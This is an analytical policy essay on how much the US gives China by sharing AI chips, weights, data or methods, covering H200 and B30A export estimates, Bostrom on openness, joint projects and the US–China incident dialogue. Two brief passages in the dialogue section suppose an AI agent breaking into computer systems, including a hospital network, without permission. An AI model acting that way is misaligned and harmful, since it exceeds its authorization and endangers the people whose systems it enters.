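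A host can also refuse particular customers. Pilz and colleagues cite Amazon's cloud business, which stopped serving the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. They suggest that cloud companies check customers' identities and watch for suspicious activity. But the host controls only the computation, so a customer that trains a model on rented chips and downloads the weights can keep using the model after the host closes the customer's account.

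If an American company publishes a training method or releases a model's weights for China's benefit, every other developer in the world gets them too. The company could instead disclose the method privately to one Chinese company, but that company could then pass it on.

Sharing data would probably give China less than sharing chips would, since Chinese developers already have most kinds of data except expert-written examples and training environments. Sharing usage records would also expose customers' conversations, so a company might have to remove some of the most useful details first.

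### What model weights contain

A model's weights are the product of the leader's compute, data and know-how. Someone who receives them doesn't need the training data, the recipe or the cluster that produced them. A follower seven months behind could run the leader's newest model on the day it received the weights.

That advantage shrinks as the follower develops its own models. If the follower would have built an equally good model seven months later, it gains at most seven months of earlier use, plus any help with later models. A leader that releases only models older than the follower's lag gives away little general capability. It could still give away more in a skill such as exploiting software flaws, where Chinese models have sometimes been further behind than their general scores suggest.

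A model's weights don't show how to build its successor. R1's weights were public from the start, yet outsiders still had to guess some of its training settings. The weights also don't show which data the developer rejected or which experiments failed. A follower that gets the weights still needs chips to run them, and with a tenth of the leader's compute it can run only about a tenth as many copies of the same model. This matters if the work is research or cyber defense.

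A leader's weights do help a follower build some later models. A follower with the leader's base model could skip the initial training, which took DeepSeek about 55 days for V3, and add its own reinforcement learning. It could also distill from the model's full probabilities for each token, which carry more information than the answers alone. These gains shrink once the leader moves to a larger model that the follower can't afford to train.

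A leader that sells access to a model keeps the weights. Pilz and colleagues point out that the developer can charge for use and apply safeguards, whereas it can never recall weights it has released. Customers can still train their own models on the model's answers, so the leader shares a little of its know-how with each sale.

### Three million H200s

Proposed sales of Nvidia's H200 are the best-documented case of sharing compute. In December 2025, when President Trump approved them, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated the effect of Nvidia selling China three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. Those chips would be about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia produced in 2026 and 3 percent in 2027. But the 2026 sales alone would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

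McGuire also considered what would happen if Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance divided the three million chips equally. Each would get 750,000, enough for a data center almost three times as powerful as the largest then operating. Data centers have since grown, and such a site would have about two-thirds of the capacity that Colossus 2 had in August 2026.

A rough calculation shows what the sale would have done to the lead. At the end of 2025 the world had about 20 million H100e. If 72 percent of these were in the US and 10 percent in China, the US had 14.4 million and China two million. Suppose both stocks grew 2.5-fold in 2026, to 36 million and five million, and China also received three million H200s. The ratio would fall from 7.2 to 4.5, which would cost the US

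log (7.2 / 4.5) / log 15 ≈ 0.17 years,

or about two months. The true cost would depend on how many of the chips went into developing new models.

### The B30A and the choice of baseline

About six weeks before the H200 decision, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). It analyzes the B30A, a chip stronger than the H200 that Nvidia was reportedly designing for the Chinese market. The B30A was expected to have half the performance of Nvidia's best chip, the B300, at about half the price, so a developer could make up the difference by connecting twice as many. IFP estimated that a B30A cluster would cost only about 20 percent more than an equally powerful B300 cluster, mainly for extra networking equipment.

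IFP then calculated how much more AI compute the US would acquire than China during 2026. Supply is flexible if chipmakers can produce extra chips for China, and fixed if each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for other buyers.

| Scenario for 2026 | US advantage, flexible supply | US advantage, fixed supply |
|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 times | 31 times |
| No exports, smugglers divert 4 percent of American chips | 11.7 times | 11.2 times |
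| China buys 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| China buys 45 percent of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| All American chipmakers sell to China on a large scale | 1.6 times | 0.9 times |

IFP's headline comparison, a fall from 31 times to less than four, compares sales with a ban that nobody evades. Smuggling does happen, so the second row is a better baseline, and it gives a fall from about 12 times to four. If those ratios lasted long enough to determine each country's total stock, sales would shorten the US lead by a little under five months. Measured from the perfect ban, they would shorten it by about nine months.

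These figures also cover only one year's purchases. Chips bought earlier would soften the effect at first, but the stock grows 2.5-fold per year, so 60 percent of it is less than a year old.

When chip supply is fixed, selling chips to China also leaves fewer for the US. Nvidia's weaker chips use the same memory, wafers and packaging lines as its best ones, so orders from China can displace American orders. Chips are a rival good in this sense, whereas a leader that publishes a method can still use it.

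IFP and McGuire both expected China to buy whatever the US allowed. IFP thought Chinese limits on imports would be brief or narrow, and McGuire called China's refusal of the weaker H20 almost certainly a negotiating tactic. Beijing has instead kept most H200s out of the mainland, which reduces the expected harm to the US from permitting sales but leaves China to decide how much the US gives away.

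### The argument for keeping China dependent

Supporters of exports argue that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's chips and software and take customers from Huawei. One objection is that Huawei's output is limited. Another, from IFP, is that Beijing can create demand for Chinese chips even when American ones are available. In 2023, for instance, it barred the American memory maker Micron from critical infrastructure. According to Anthropic, which favors tighter controls, an executive at a large Chinese cloud company also dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's push for self-sufficiency.

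A sale of three million H200s would increase China's compute unless it reduced Chinese production by about three million H100 equivalents. Huawei was expected to make 880,000 in 2026, and Chinese memory alone would support about one million in 2028. Even if the sale stopped all of Huawei's production, the lost output would take roughly three years to offset the chips sold.

The case for selling chips to China is stronger over a longer period. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, China makes 12 million to 18 million H100e in 2030. If earlier sales cut that by a quarter, China would make 3 million to 4.5 million fewer that year. Sales could then benefit a leader that cares most about the 2030s, but they are a poor choice for one that expects the next few years to matter most, because China would get the chips now and lose the production later.

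Dependence could also give the US some leverage, since it could threaten to stop selling, but the threat would cover only future deliveries, and a buyer that expects a cutoff can stockpile. IFP assumes such stockpiling in its scenario where China buys 45 percent of Nvidia's planned output. Chinese buyers similarly stockpiled chipmaking equipment in 2024, when several equipment makers earned well over 40 percent of their revenue in China. Renting out chips would give more leverage, because the supplier could cut off access at once.

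### Openness in the short and long term

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) examined what happens when developers publish their code and ideas freely. He argued that in the short term, openness lets more people use existing methods at little extra cost. He expected this effect to be small because developers already published so much. Laboratories have since become more secretive, so a return to openness would now release more.

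Over a longer period, openness can affect how much research companies do. A company that can't keep an idea to itself earns less from it, and may invest less in finding the next one. Bostrom lists several reasons why it might continue anyway:

- Copying takes time, so the inventor still has a short period of exclusive use.
- Doing original research helps a company understand and use other people's results.
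- Talented researchers prefer employers that let them publish.
- The inventor may own something that becomes more valuable when the idea spreads.

Bostrom illustrates the last point with a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore. Other companies can copy the technique, but the inventor still profits from its own deposits. Similarly, an AI developer with far more compute than its rivals can publish a training method and still get the most use out of it.

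Bostrom is mainly concerned about the long term. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mostly in computation and data, and more of them can work near the frontier. The leader then has less time to spare. Bostrom imagines a developer that needs six extra months to make a finished system safe. With a seven-month lead, it could do that work and stay ahead. If it had published a secret that gave it 1.8 months of that lead, it would have only 5.2 months left and would fall behind before it finished. A close race also makes it harder for developers to accept a safety measure that slows the system down.

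How much openness tightens the race depends on how much more compute the leader has. In the starting case of the erosion model, a leader with ten times the follower's compute is 12 months ahead, and would still be 10 months ahead if it disclosed every method immediately. With equal compute, disclosure would cut its lead from six weeks to nothing. Bostrom's worry therefore applies more to rival American companies with similar resources than to the US and China at present.

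Bostrom notes that information released long before the critical stage would probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness gives away little. A developer could be open at first and become secretive later, but if it can change its policy at any time, its early openness doesn't commit it to sharing the eventual benefits.

### What joint projects would pool

Published proposals for a joint frontier project mostly concern allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership in which the US, its allies and private companies would pool money to build computing clusters for frontier training runs. A cluster typically costs about ten times as much as one training run on it, which is a reason to share the expense. The partnership could add to national computing projects or replace them.

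Such a partnership would pool chips first. Members that trained a model together would also have to decide who could see the code, keep the weights and use the cluster afterward. A member whose engineers worked on the training run would learn how to build another model, which access to the finished model alone would teach it little about. The engineers would keep that skill even if the project ended, as British scientists kept theirs when the US stopped nuclear cooperation in 1946.

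The proposals are vaguer about rivals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open research question how an American national project could bring in foreign developers. It also mentions benefit sharing, which might help countries replace threats to sabotage each other's projects with a verifiable agreement. A country can share benefits, such as income or medical discoveries, without handing over any of the means to build the next model.

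Rivals have pooled resources before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the International Space Station and the experimental fusion reactor ITER. Each project cost more than any one country wanted to pay or needed skills that no one country had. ITER is nine years behind schedule, and a delay like that would be a serious drawback in AI, where a lead lasts months.

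Research on safety alone can also strengthen a rival. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it safer but also more useful. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint work can reveal secrets about other technologies and give a partner the chance to plant hidden flaws. They consider four areas of cooperation:

- Methods for verifying claims about AI systems are relatively safe to develop together, because they can confirm what a country has declared without revealing more.
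- Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly write down what both sides already know.
- Shared infrastructure is riskier, since a partner could use computing power lent for safety experiments to build something harmful.
- Joint testing can require sensitive knowledge. Measuring whether a model could attack a power grid, for instance, may mean describing the grid's weaknesses.

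### The US–China dialogue

Public accounts of the new dialogue between the two governments cover warnings and testing, not joint development. The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's Foreign Ministry described a discussion of risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. In September, InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the two sides had not said what information they would share.

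In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other promptly about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. He did not mention pooling chips, data, weights or research staff.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Trump doesn't want to share the American lead with China, and that experts expect incident notices rather than technological cooperation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into computer systems without permission could trigger a notice. Both governments would first need domestic rules that make companies report such events.

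Even a warning can give something away. If the US told China that an agent had broken into a hospital network on its own, China would learn that an American system could do this. That would end the first stage of a follower's delay, when it doesn't yet know that something works. The warning gives away little if the incident would become public anyway. Exchanging test methods reveals more, particularly if the tests show which dangerous skills each side has found.

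### Whether a cheap offer is worth accepting

If methods leak within months, a leader loses little by sharing them. In the earlier example, sharing shortens its lead by 1.8 months for half a year, and it might ask for inspections or a limit on dangerous training runs in return. But the follower gains equally little, and a government is unlikely to open its data centers to inspectors for something it could soon get anyway.

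The method may still be useful in other ways. A 1.5-fold gain in efficiency gives a follower with 500,000 H100e the equivalent of 250,000 more chips for six months. The leader could provide the same benefit by lending that many chips, but then it couldn't use them itself. Sharing the method lets the leader keep all its chips and saves the follower the experiments needed to find the method.

A country can sometimes make itself safer by sharing technology with a rival. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the US shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized people from setting off a nuclear weapon. The design was simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and both countries benefited from a lower risk of accidental war. Sharing a method for keeping AI agents within their instructions could also benefit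 both sides, if the method doesn't make the agents much more capable.

The leader could make a larger offer by promising to disclose every new method promptly. In the erosion model, a leader with a tenfold compute advantage would shorten its lead by two months for as long as it kept this promise. But the follower couldn't easily tell whether the leader was holding back its best methods, and if the follower broke the agreement, the leader couldn't take back what it had already disclosed.

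Metered compute avoids both problems, because the follower can measure how much it receives and the leader can stop supplying it. Anthropic argues that the US will have the most influence over Chinese safety practices if it keeps a large lead. Rented compute could give China a reason to cooperate that a lead alone does not, but only if China trusts the supply to continue. The American rule of November 2026 has given China reason to doubt that it will.
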